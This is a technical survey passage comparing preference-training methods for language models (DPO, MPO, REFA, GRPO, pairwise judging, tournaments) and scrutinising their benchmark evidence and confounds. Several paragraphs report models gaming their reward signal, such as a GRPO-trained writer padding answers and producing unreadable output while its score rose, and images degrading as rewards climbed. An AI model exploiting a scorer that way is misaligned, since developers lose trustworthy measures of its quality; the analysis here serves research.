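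Training on one pair does not prevent this problem, since the usual recipe would pair the flattering answer, scored 10, with the response scored 5. Using the order of all the responses reduces the harm to the middling ones. In all-pairs DPO, each response scored 6 is rejected against the flattering answer but preferred over the response scored 5, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel at the start of training.

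W-MPO gives the mis-scored flattering answer the largest weight in the group. With a multiplier of 0.5, its weight is 5.08, compared with 2.40 for the response scored 5 and 1.45 for each of the others. As with other lone favorites, the weighting still reduces the answer's first push, from +0.75 to +0.51. Weighting hurts when a good response is scored too low. Suppose four responses deserve 7, 6, 6 and 5, but an unusual format leads the scorer to give the best one a 1. Its first push is −0.25 without weights and −0.51 with them.

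Gupta and colleagues nonetheless describe W-MPO as "robust to noise close to median responses" and say that their experiments demonstrate it, but the main experiments compare win rates, and none adds noise to the scores. The claim has some basis, because outliers dominate the weighted loss and responses near the middle have less influence. If the scores are 9, 6.1, 5.9 and 3, a small error can swap the two middle responses and reverse their labels. Each is then pushed in the wrong direction by 0.25 without weights, and by about 0.10 with a multiplier of 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.1, close to the mild weighting that seemed to work best, the push is 0.21, so the protection almost disappears. Plain deviations handle this case better than either version, because the middle responses would get only +0.1 and −0.1, compared with +3 and −3 for the outer two.

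In the REFA paper, Gupta and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend deviation weights for off-policy data with reliable scores, and report that the unweighted loss does well on-policy, "where reward model noise is a greater concern". A likely reason is that on-policy answers all come from one model and tend to be closer in quality, whereas UltraFeedback's off-policy groups mix answers from strong and weak models. In the MPO results, however, weighting did not consistently help more off-policy. It added 1.3 and 3.1 points to the length-controlled win rates of two models on-policy, and 1.9 and 1.7 points off-policy. The on-policy groups left out the middle response of five, which may have removed some of the noisiest labels.

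### Preferences that no single score can express

More accurate scoring would not help if the preferences don't fit on one scale. Suppose three people compare answers A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two out of three people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair, when 67% actually prefer one of the two answers.

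Pairwise judging records the cycle and lets a response's value depend on the responses it is compared with. If the policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins about 62% of its comparisons with the policy's responses, counting a comparison with another C as half a win. Training on those comparisons would favor C, but once C became common, B would win most often, and training could keep moving the policy from one answer to the next around the cycle. Turning the comparisons into one number per response can hide the cycle again. In a group with one copy of each answer, all three have an expected win rate of one half, so their deviations from the group mean are zero.

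Raters can also disagree without forming a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters give A a 7 and B a 6, while the other 40% give A a 2 and B a 9. The average scores are 5.0 for A and 7.2 for B, so a group-mean method would favor B, yet A wins 60% of comparisons. The average reflects how strongly raters feel, but it assumes that one rater's points are worth the same as another's. A majority vote avoids this assumption but ignores strength of feeling. Neither result shows that the raters are divided. An average of 6, for example, may come from unanimous sixes or from equal numbers of nines and threes.

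Language models that act as judges produce cycles too, though many of these probably reflect confusion rather than a real preference. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became more cyclic as the models under comparison got closer in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was more cyclic throughout, perhaps because it could not tell the answers apart and its biases determined its choices. If three responses were compared in pairs and each comparison were decided by a coin toss, a cycle would result a quarter of the time. According to *ELSPR* (2025), an earlier attempt to reduce cycles with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. Responses from a single policy are often close in quality, so groups sampled for training are a likely place for such cycles.

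### Pairwise judging inside the group

Several methods keep GRPO's group but replace the scores with the results of comparisons between its members. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, apply this to models that generate images. A judge compares every pair of images for a prompt, and each image's reward is its win rate against the others:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1[\,y_i\text{ beats }y_j\,].$$

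GRPO then subtracts the mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation as usual. If there are no ties, an image's deviation from the mean is proportional to its wins minus its losses, and so is its weight in the first gradient step of all-pairs DPO. A group of eight images requires 28 pairwise comparisons.

Wang and colleagues use win rates to avoid what they call an "illusory advantage", the inflation of tiny score gaps when they are divided by the group's standard deviation. Win rates limit outliers, because no image can do better than win every comparison, but they don't remove the inflation. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the differences in quality. Wang and colleagues count the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but it helps only when the judge can really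 tell the images apart.

They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. On UniGenBench, a 600-prompt test of how faithfully images follow their prompts, training with win rates raised the model's score from 61.30 to 69.46, while training with the best single-image reward model raised it to 63.62. Training on single-image scores also produced oversaturated or unnaturally dark images while the rewards kept rising. But the pairwise judge was a different model from the single-image scorers, so the gain may come partly from a better judge.

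In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) train models for creative writing with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). BRPO picks one response from the group at random as a reference and compares the others with it, so a group of sixteen needs 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, so BRPO does not subtract a mean or use a standard deviation.

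A very good or very bad reference would give nearly every response an advantage of the same sign, so BRPO drops the prompt if the group's average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With a consistent judge and groups of sixteen, this would discard about two prompts in five and leave only references from the middle of the group. Comparing responses with the reference then amounts to splitting the group somewhere near its median.

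Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO, which used a reward model that scores each response on its own. Starting from Qwen3-32B-Base, BRPO reached 3.84 on their own writing test and GRPO reached 2.83. The GRPO model scored higher on the public WritingBench (8.87 to 8.29), but much of its output had become unreadable, so they consider that score inflated. The GRPO model also padded its answers with justifications, which had an average length of 417 units, compared with 58 for BRPO.

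When both methods started from a model that had already learned from example answers, their scores on their own test were close, at 3.93 and 3.69. Human evaluators called 120 of 166 comparisons ties. They preferred the BRPO model's answer in 28 and the GRPO model's in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model, agreeing with human preferences 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two writing datasets, compared with 64.7% and 62.8%. Better judgment on ordinary answers therefore can't explain BRPO's results. The pairwise judge may have been harder to exploit because it wrote a critique before choosing, or the cruder advantages may have helped. The experiment changed the judge and the algorithm together, so it doesn't show which of these mattered.

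**Tournaments.** ArenaRL ranks the whole group without comparing every pair. It generates one response without random sampling and compares each of the others with this anchor. The results determine the seeding for a knockout tournament, in which the top seed meets the bottom seed so that good responses don't eliminate each other early. A response's rank depends on how far it gets, and its average score across comparisons breaks ties. ArenaRL then spaces the ranks evenly between 0 and 1 and applies GRPO's usual formula, so every group has the same set of advantages.

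Zhang and colleagues tested this format against four others on Open-Travel, their benchmark of 250 travel-planning requests. Every group had eight responses, and the win rates are against answers from a strong closed model:

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
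| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

With 250 requests, the standard error is around 3 points, so the scores in the lower half of the table are too close to rank. The result still suggests that 14 comparisons can do about as well as 28. Increasing the group size helped more than changing the format. The seeded knockout reached 20.8% with two responses per prompt and 41.8% with sixteen.

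GRPO with single scores reached 16.4% on the same benchmark, no better than the starting model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging, because ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge received only the final answer, and the benchmark grades both the process and the answer. One of the two models that graded the benchmark was also ArenaRL's judge during training. On Open-DeepResearch, ArenaRL scored 64.3% to GRPO's 25.2%, but the GRPO model produced a valid answer to only 17 of the 100 requests. ArenaRL's lead was smaller on three writing benchmarks, at 80.3 to 73.6.

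The experiments also lack a baseline that uses the same number of judge calls to score each response repeatedly. ArenaRL judges each pair of responses twice, once in each order, to cancel position bias. A group of sixteen takes 60 calls, enough to score every response almost four times.

### Whether judges do better with single responses or pairs

The case for these methods assumes that judges compare similar responses more reliably than they score them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite when one response was superficially appealing. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the one a judge had liked less to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of preferences based on single scores.

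They also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions equally well. Judges scoring each answer separately gave identical scores in 85–93% of the pairs, while judges comparing the two answers declared a tie in only 2–7%. Identical scores are the right result for a group method here because they produce no update, whereas a forced choice would train the policy on tone or length.

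But single scores may be robust partly because they are insensitive. A judge that gives most acceptable answers the same mark is hard to mislead, but it also misses small improvements, which is the problem ArenaRL was designed to solve. The judges in these tests were general-purpose models, whereas Jia and colleagues trained theirs to critique writing, which may be why their policy didn't learn to pad its answers.

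Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that direct comparison strengthens judges' bias toward long answers and an authoritative tone. Their method, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each response separately before comparing them. PREPAIR improved pairwise judging on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, and was more accurate on MT-Bench than scoring each response on its own.

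## Benchmark results of the set-contrast methods

The published evidence for set-contrast losses comes mainly from three chat benchmarks on which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. Gupta and colleagues, who designed SWEPO, MPO, REFA and AMPO, ran the tests themselves in 2024 and 2025, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing training methods.

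### Three benchmarks with GPT-4 as judge

Meng and colleagues give these details of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 questions from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 technical requests | An older GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions in eight categories | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average mark from 1 to 10 |

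On AlpacaEval 2 the judge and the opponent are the same model, so any bias GPT-4 Turbo has toward its own style lowers every other model's score. High scores also don't fully carry over to real users' preferences. In September 2024, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Meng and colleagues had trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, while a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo had 55.0%. On Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, the same Gemma model ranked 25th. The version without SimPO training ranked 36th, so users also preferred the SimPO-trained model, as the benchmark had indicated.

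Arena-Hard doesn't adjust for length, and long answers seem to do well on it. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, a pairwise method called CPO had a length-controlled win rate 3 points below DPO's, but it scored 6.3 points above DPO on Arena-Hard, with answers 57% longer.

MT-Bench has too few prompts to separate methods with similar scores. Meng and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B with nine methods, and the resulting models scored between 7.9 and 8.3. The starting model scored 8.1. Scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same starting model 6.9.

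The standard error of an AlpacaEval 2 win rate is between 1 and 1.5 points for models of this size. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points.

### Results on UltraFeedback's own responses

For their off-policy runs, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on example conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback. MPO split each group of four responses at its mean. The table shows length-controlled win rates (LC) and Arena-Hard scores:

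| Method | Mistral, LC | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, LC | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO on fixed data | 10.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO on all six pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| MPO, best response against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
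| W-MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

W-MPO beat DPO by 3.7 and 3.2 points on length-controlled win rate, but by only 1.1 and 1.5 points on raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, the differences were only 0.1 and 0 points. Most of the gain in win rate therefore comes from the adjustment for length, which suggests that W-MPO's answers were about as likely to win as DPO's and somewhat shorter. That would still be an improvement, though a smaller one than it appears from the length-controlled win rates.

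Gupta and colleagues ran DPO themselves here, which makes this their fairest comparison, but DPO results can vary between papers. Meng and colleagues had trained DPO on the same dataset from the same kind of starting models and got 15.1% for Mistral and 18.2% for Llama 3. The two papers' DPO results differ by 1.5 points in one direction and 1.3 in the other, about as much as the 1.8 and 1.5 points by which unweighted MPO beat DPO. Against Meng and colleagues' DPO results, W-MPO would lead by 5.2 points on Mistral and 1.9 on Llama 3.

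The row in which only the best response counts as preferred is more informative than the DPO row, because it uses the same data and loss as MPO and differs only in where it divides the group. Splitting at the mean did better on all four measures, by 1.1 to 3.2 points. So treating a second good response as good, instead of pushing it down with the bad ones, seems to help when the responses come from a mixture of strong and weak models.

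DPO on all six pairs did worse than ordinary DPO in every comparison, with drops on Arena-Hard of 3.9 points for Mistral and 4.8 for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues had also found no benefit from training on every pair. But Gupta and colleagues report one learning rate for all the baselines on a given model, whereas Meng and colleagues, who searched four rates for each method, found that the best rate differs between methods and greatly affects the scores. Six pairs per prompt can also mean six times as many updates, which might call for a lower rate.

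### GRPO without fresh responses

GRPO barely improved on the starting models, but this is weak evidence of how well it works as developers normally run it. The policy gradient requires responses from the policy itself. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so GRPO's update no longer points in the direction that raises the policy's expected reward.

Training on fixed data also removes the feedback that reinforcement learning relies on. If a policy starts producing rambling answers during a normal GRPO run, those answers appear in the next batch, the scorer gives them low scores, and the update makes them less likely. With fixed data, the policy's new answers never appear in a batch, so scoring can't correct the rambling.

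Clipping may also have held the policy back. It normally limits only the change since the latest batch. If Gupta and colleagues kept GRPO's clipping but measured every change from the starting model, the same limit would have applied to the total change over training, whereas DPO and MPO have no such limit.

### On-policy results and the choice of scorer

The on-policy runs started from the chat versions of the two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored their responses. MPO contrasted the top two of five responses with the bottom two instead of splitting the group at its mean.

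On Llama 3, MPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. This is the most impressive gap in the MPO paper, but the two models didn't learn from the same data. Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figure from the SimPO paper, where Meng and colleagues had labelled the responses with PairRM, a weaker scorer. Meng and colleagues later repeated their experiments with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and the picture changed:

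| Method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Scorer | LC | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| MPO | Skywork | 49.0 | 50.6 | 46.2 |
| W-MPO | Skywork | 52.1 | 52.5 | – |

Using ArmoRM's labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, which cut MPO's apparent lead from 8.7 points to 0.8, well within the sampling error. The gap in raw win rate shrank from 12.7 points to 3.1. A change of scorer can therefore produce nearly the whole gain that the MPO paper credits to the loss, although the comparison isn't an exact control, since the Skywork model may be a better or worse labeller than ArmoRM for this purpose.

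(A later table in the same paper gives DPO's rates as 41.1% length-controlled and 37.8% raw. These match Meng and colleagues' figures for R-DPO, a variant that corrects for length. With the right figures, DPO's raw rate on this model is 2.4 points below its length-controlled rate instead of 3.3.)

MPO's lead over DPO is harder to discount on Arena-Hard, where it is 13.6 points with PairRM's labels and still 11.0 with ArmoRM's. Long answers may account for part of this lead. MPO's raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers are long, and the CPO example shows that length can add several points on this benchmark.

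Another part may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard in Meng and colleagues' evaluation and 26.9 in the one Gupta and colleagues ran for AMPO. Its length-controlled win rate was also 2.4 points higher in the second evaluation. Settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, can change scores in this way. In a test on Mistral-Base, MPO's win rate was highest with no randomness, at about 20.5%, and fell as the temperature rose. Meng and colleagues had used a temperature of 0.7 for that model.

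Together, these two effects could explain much of the 11 points. Still, the Arena-Hard result remains the best evidence that on-policy MPO does something that DPO with a good scorer doesn't.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MPO's lead over the copied DPO figures was much smaller, at 1.4 points of length-controlled win rate and 6.4 points on Arena-Hard. If a better scorer had helped DPO a quarter as much as it did on Llama 3, the 1.4-point lead would have disappeared.

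### The missing comparison with SimPO

Gupta and colleagues took most of their baselines from the SimPO paper, but their main tables leave out SimPO itself. Its published length-controlled win rates are higher than W-MPO's in three of the four settings:

| Starting model | SimPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, off-policy | 21.5 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-Base, off-policy | 22.0 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
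| Mistral-Instruct, on-policy | 32.1 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, on-policy | 44.7 | 49.0 | 52.1 |

These SimPO figures use PairRM's labels in the two on-policy rows. With ArmoRM's labels, SimPO is ahead of W-MPO in the last row too, by 1.6 points, although W-MPO's raw win rate is still 5 points higher.

The off-policy rows have no such complication, because both methods used GPT-4's scores of the same responses. There, SimPO beats W-MPO by 1.2 and 1.9 points on length-controlled win rate, and by 3.8 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, using one pair per prompt and no deviations. Unlike DPO, SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, drops the reference model, and requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a fixed margin. In these experiments, those changes to the pairwise loss helped at least as much as moving from pairs to sets.

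A developer can make both changes at once. Gupta and colleagues built a version of MPO without a reference model and report that it beat SimPO on both instruction-tuned models. This would be good evidence for sets if both methods had learned from the same labels, but it is unclear from their description of the test whether they did.

### REFA against SimPO

REFA develops the same idea, and here Gupta and colleagues do include SimPO in the comparison. Off-policy, the unweighted version reached length-controlled win rates of 22.8% on Mistral-Base and 25.6% on Llama-3-Base, 1.3 and 3.6 points above SimPO's. Deviation weights raised REFA's rates to 24.6% and 26.6%. The SimPO figures again come from Meng and colleagues, but both methods used the same training responses and scores, so these gaps can't be due to the scorer.

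On Arena-Hard, weighted REFA scored about the same as SimPO. Both scored 16.6 on Mistral, and on Llama 3 REFA scored 23.7 to SimPO's 23.4. The unweighted version scored 0.9 points below SimPO on Mistral and 2.0 above it on Llama 3. As with MPO, the off-policy gains appear mainly on AlpacaEval 2. REFA also penalizes ending responses early, so the results don't isolate the effect of using sets.

The on-policy results have the same scorer problem, because REFA was trained on Skywork's scores, while the SimPO results beside it come from training on PairRM's labels. Even so, REFA and SimPO scored almost the same on Mistral-Instruct, at 32.5% and 32.1%. On Llama-3-Instruct, REFA reached 49.7%, which is 5 points above SimPO with PairRM and 4 points below SimPO with ArmoRM.

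A simpler version of REFA, with only the best response as preferred, did about as well on-policy, with length-controlled win rates of 33.1% on Mistral and 49.6% on Llama 3. A second preferred response therefore didn't help here, although it fairly clearly helped MPO off-policy. This is probably because five samples from one model differ less in quality than UltraFeedback's mixture of responses, so including the second-best one in the preferred set changes little.

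### Repeated rounds of training

In the iterated runs, Gupta and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's prompts among three rounds. In each round the current model wrote new responses, and Gupta and colleagues scored and selected them as before. The comparison is with SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), an earlier method that also trains in rounds. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Round | SPPO, Llama 3 | MPO, Llama 3 | REFA, Llama 3 | SPPO, Mistral | MPO, Mistral | REFA, Mistral |
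|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 34.9 |

The SPPO figures come from SPPO's own paper, which first appeared in May 2024. The report on Skywork's reward models followed in October, so SPPO was almost certainly trained with a different scorer than MPO. On Llama 3, MPO led by 12.8 points after the first round and 15.0 after the third. Between those rounds, MPO gained 9.2 points and SPPO gained 7.1. Most of the difference was therefore present after the first round, and either a better scorer or a better loss could explain it.

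Three rounds of MPO brought Llama 3 to a length-controlled win rate of 53.75%, about the same as the 53.7% it had reached after a single round of SimPO with ArmoRM's labels. MPO did much better on Arena-Hard, scoring 49.2 against SimPO's 36.5.

REFA's best-known result, a 60.29% win rate for Llama 3, is the raw rate after the third round. The length-controlled rate was 52.17%. The gap grew from 1.3 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 8.1 in the third, so the model's answers probably became longer with each round. The penalty on early endings may have encouraged this, as may a scorer bias toward longer answers, which would compound over the rounds. On Mistral, REFA's Arena-Hard score fell from 26.8 to 23.8 in the last round while both of its AlpacaEval 2 win rates kept rising.

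### More responses, fewer prompts and equal time

Several smaller experiments test whether the extra responses are worth generating. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two to eight responses per prompt, and its AlpacaEval 2 results improved steadily as the number increased. They conclude that suboptimal responses carry a useful signal, but the best response also tends to be better in a larger group. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two random responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 above. Training with DPO on the best and worst of the same eight responses would show how much of the improvement comes from having a better top response.

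The comparison with less data is better designed than it first appears. On Mistral-7B, MPO with a quarter of the prompts beat DPO with half of them on length-controlled win rate. MPO uses four responses per prompt and DPO uses two, so both trained on the same number of responses:

$$\tfrac14\times 4=\tfrac12\times 2 .$$

For a fixed number of training responses, having more responses per prompt did better than having more prompts. The loss also changed, so the result supports the MPO recipe as a whole, not the allocation alone. The result doesn't conflict with the argument that sampling error depends on the total number of responses, because that argument was about average attributes such as length, and this result is about win rates.

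MPO takes longer per training step than DPO because it processes more text, so Gupta and colleagues compared the two on Mistral-7B after equal amounts of training time. MPO was ahead at every checkpoint, which suggests that its gains do not come only from more computation. The comparison excludes the time spent generating and scoring responses, but including it would not favour DPO, which would need the same group of responses to find the best and worst.

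They also found that a small $\beta$ of 0.01 gave results comparable to larger values with fewer passes through the data and lower learning rates. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could improve AlpacaEval 2 results for both DPO and SimPO on Mistral-Base. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

### Whether the gain from weighting is real

Deviation weights improve on-policy results by 1.3 points on Mistral-Instruct and 3.1 points on Llama-3-Instruct. The standard errors of these gains are about 2.0 and 2.1 points, so neither gain on its own is clearly different from zero.

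The off-policy gains of 1.9 and 1.7 points strengthen the case for weighting. All four comparisons favour it, and the average gain of 2.0 points is roughly twice its standard error. That would normally be moderate evidence, but it is weaker here for two reasons. First, the standard errors don't include the variation from training the same model again. Second, W-MPO has a setting that MPO lacks, the strength of the weights, and Gupta and colleagues compared several values of it on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The 20.3% they report for Mistral-Base is the score of the best value, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result.

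The weights were apparently not tuned on Arena-Hard, so it could have served as a check. In the off-policy setting, weighting lowered the Arena-Hard score by 0.4 points on Mistral and raised it by 0.1 points on Llama 3.

### AMPO and its baseline

AMPO's only trained baseline is a SimPO model trained on the best and worst responses, which has a length-controlled win rate of 47.6%. This differs from both SimPO results published by Meng and colleagues, so Gupta and colleagues probably trained the model themselves. If they used the same 32 responses per prompt and Skywork scores as for AMPO, this baseline is fairer than those in the on-policy MPO and REFA tables.

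This baseline may also be unusually weak. *Finding the Sweet Spot* showed that pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses works less well when the sample is very large. SimPO's published length-controlled win rate with five responses per prompt and ArmoRM's labels is 53.7%, above all three versions of AMPO. However, AMPO's best version beats that SimPO model on raw win rate (52.1% against 47.5%) and Arena-Hard (39.4 against 36.5).

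BottomK, which contrasts the best response with several of the worst, is the closest match to the SimPO baseline. It gained 3.2 points of length-controlled win rate over SimPO but only 0.7 on Arena-Hard. Its Arena-Hard score of 35.3 is well below the 43.2 that REFA reached with one preferred response, the same scorer and five samples per prompt. The two runs differ in other settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, but it gives no evidence that BottomK's 32 samples are better than five.

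Gupta and colleagues also tested the trained models at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Win rates generally fell as the temperature rose. SimPO and BottomK were more sensitive to temperature than the two versions that choose rejected responses with a wide range of meanings.

### Better chat, worse mathematics

All these comparisons measure how well a model chats. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on other skills and found that preference training often made them worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 68.7% correctly before training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. With ArmoRM's labels, the scores after training were somewhat higher, at 54.5% for DPO and 55.7% for SimPO. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose in both cases.

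The damage depended heavily on the learning rate. After users complained about the released SimPO model, Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 again at lower rates and tested each version with a different set of prompts, which gave higher GSM8K scores overall. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
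| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

SimPO's 53.7%, which puts it ahead of MPO and AMPO, thus came with a loss of 21 points in mathematics. At the next lower rate, SimPO kept nearly all its mathematical skill but reached only 44.6%. If MPO's 49.0% came without such a loss, MPO would be the better method for most purposes. The main experiments on MPO, REFA and AMPO cover only the three chat benchmarks, so they don't show whether MPO lost mathematical skill.

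MPO may have a similar problem. Meng and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses may hurt mathematics because the gap between two responses can widen without the preferred one becoming more likely, which can also happen with MPO's loss. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response increased SimPO's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, but reduced its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

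The trade-off doesn't occur in every model. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4% and the GSM8K score from 87.4% to 88.0%. Changing the learning rate had little effect on either. They attribute the contrast to an unidentified difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

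## Direct comparisons of pairwise and group-mean training

To find out whether a group mean works better than pairs, researchers need to train the same starting model both ways and keep everything else equal:

- the scorer, whose choice alone moved DPO's win rate by almost 8 points in the SimPO experiments
- the prompts
- the number of responses per prompt
- the freshness of the responses, meaning how recent a version of the policy wrote them
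- the amount of computation
- the effort spent on tuning each method

Many published comparisons test a reward-model method against DPO trained on ready-made pairs. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes such a method, acknowledges that its own comparison with DPO is of this kind, so the two methods didn't learn from the same information. None of the experiments below clearly meets all six conditions, but some come close to changing one thing at a time.

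### RLOO against DPO, PPO and best-of-group training

In *Back to Basics*, researchers at the company Cohere trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Pythia and Llama, to summarize posts or to answer users in dialogue. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 of each model's answers with reference answers. RAFT, one of the methods in the test, samples a group of responses, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it. These are the win rates:

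| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, groups of four | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, groups of two | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, groups of four | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, groups of two | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With groups of four, RLOO beat DPO by 11.3 points on summaries. For Llama on dialogue, it won by only 2.2 points, about the size of the sampling error. DPO learned from pairs that people had labelled in advance, while RLOO generated new responses during training and learned from a reward model's scores of them. RLOO's advantage could therefore come from the new responses, the reward model or the loss.

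Length also complicates the comparison. On dialogue with Llama, answers averaged 104 tokens after DPO, 61 after RLOO and 17 after PPO. These win rates don't adjust for length, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, which may have helped DPO. PPO's very short answers suggest that the run was badly tuned, and PPO did much better in a later study.

RAFT is the fairer comparison because it used the same scorer and number of responses, and equally fresh data. RLOO beat it in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. RLOO trains on every response in the group, including those it should make less likely, whereas RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring one. RLOO was also more robust when the researchers added strong random noise to the scores. Noise can easily change which response scores highest, and RAFT then trains the model on the wrong one.

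### Fresh responses and the choice of loss

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of the loss. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used 1,000 prompts from WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), and scored the responses with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, and GRPO trained on all of them. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by length, so it is close to Dr. GRPO.

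In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the online runs, the current policy wrote them at every update. In between, the "semi-online" runs replaced the model that writes the responses with the current policy every 5 or 10 updates. Two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
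|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO, with the same loss, raised scores by 12 to 30 points. Switching from online DPO to GRPO, with equally fresh data, changed them by −8 to +4 points. Data freshness therefore mattered far more than the choice between pairs and a group mean. Comparing only offline DPO with GRPO would have shown GRPO ahead by 16 to 22 points, and a reader might have credited that lead to the group mean.

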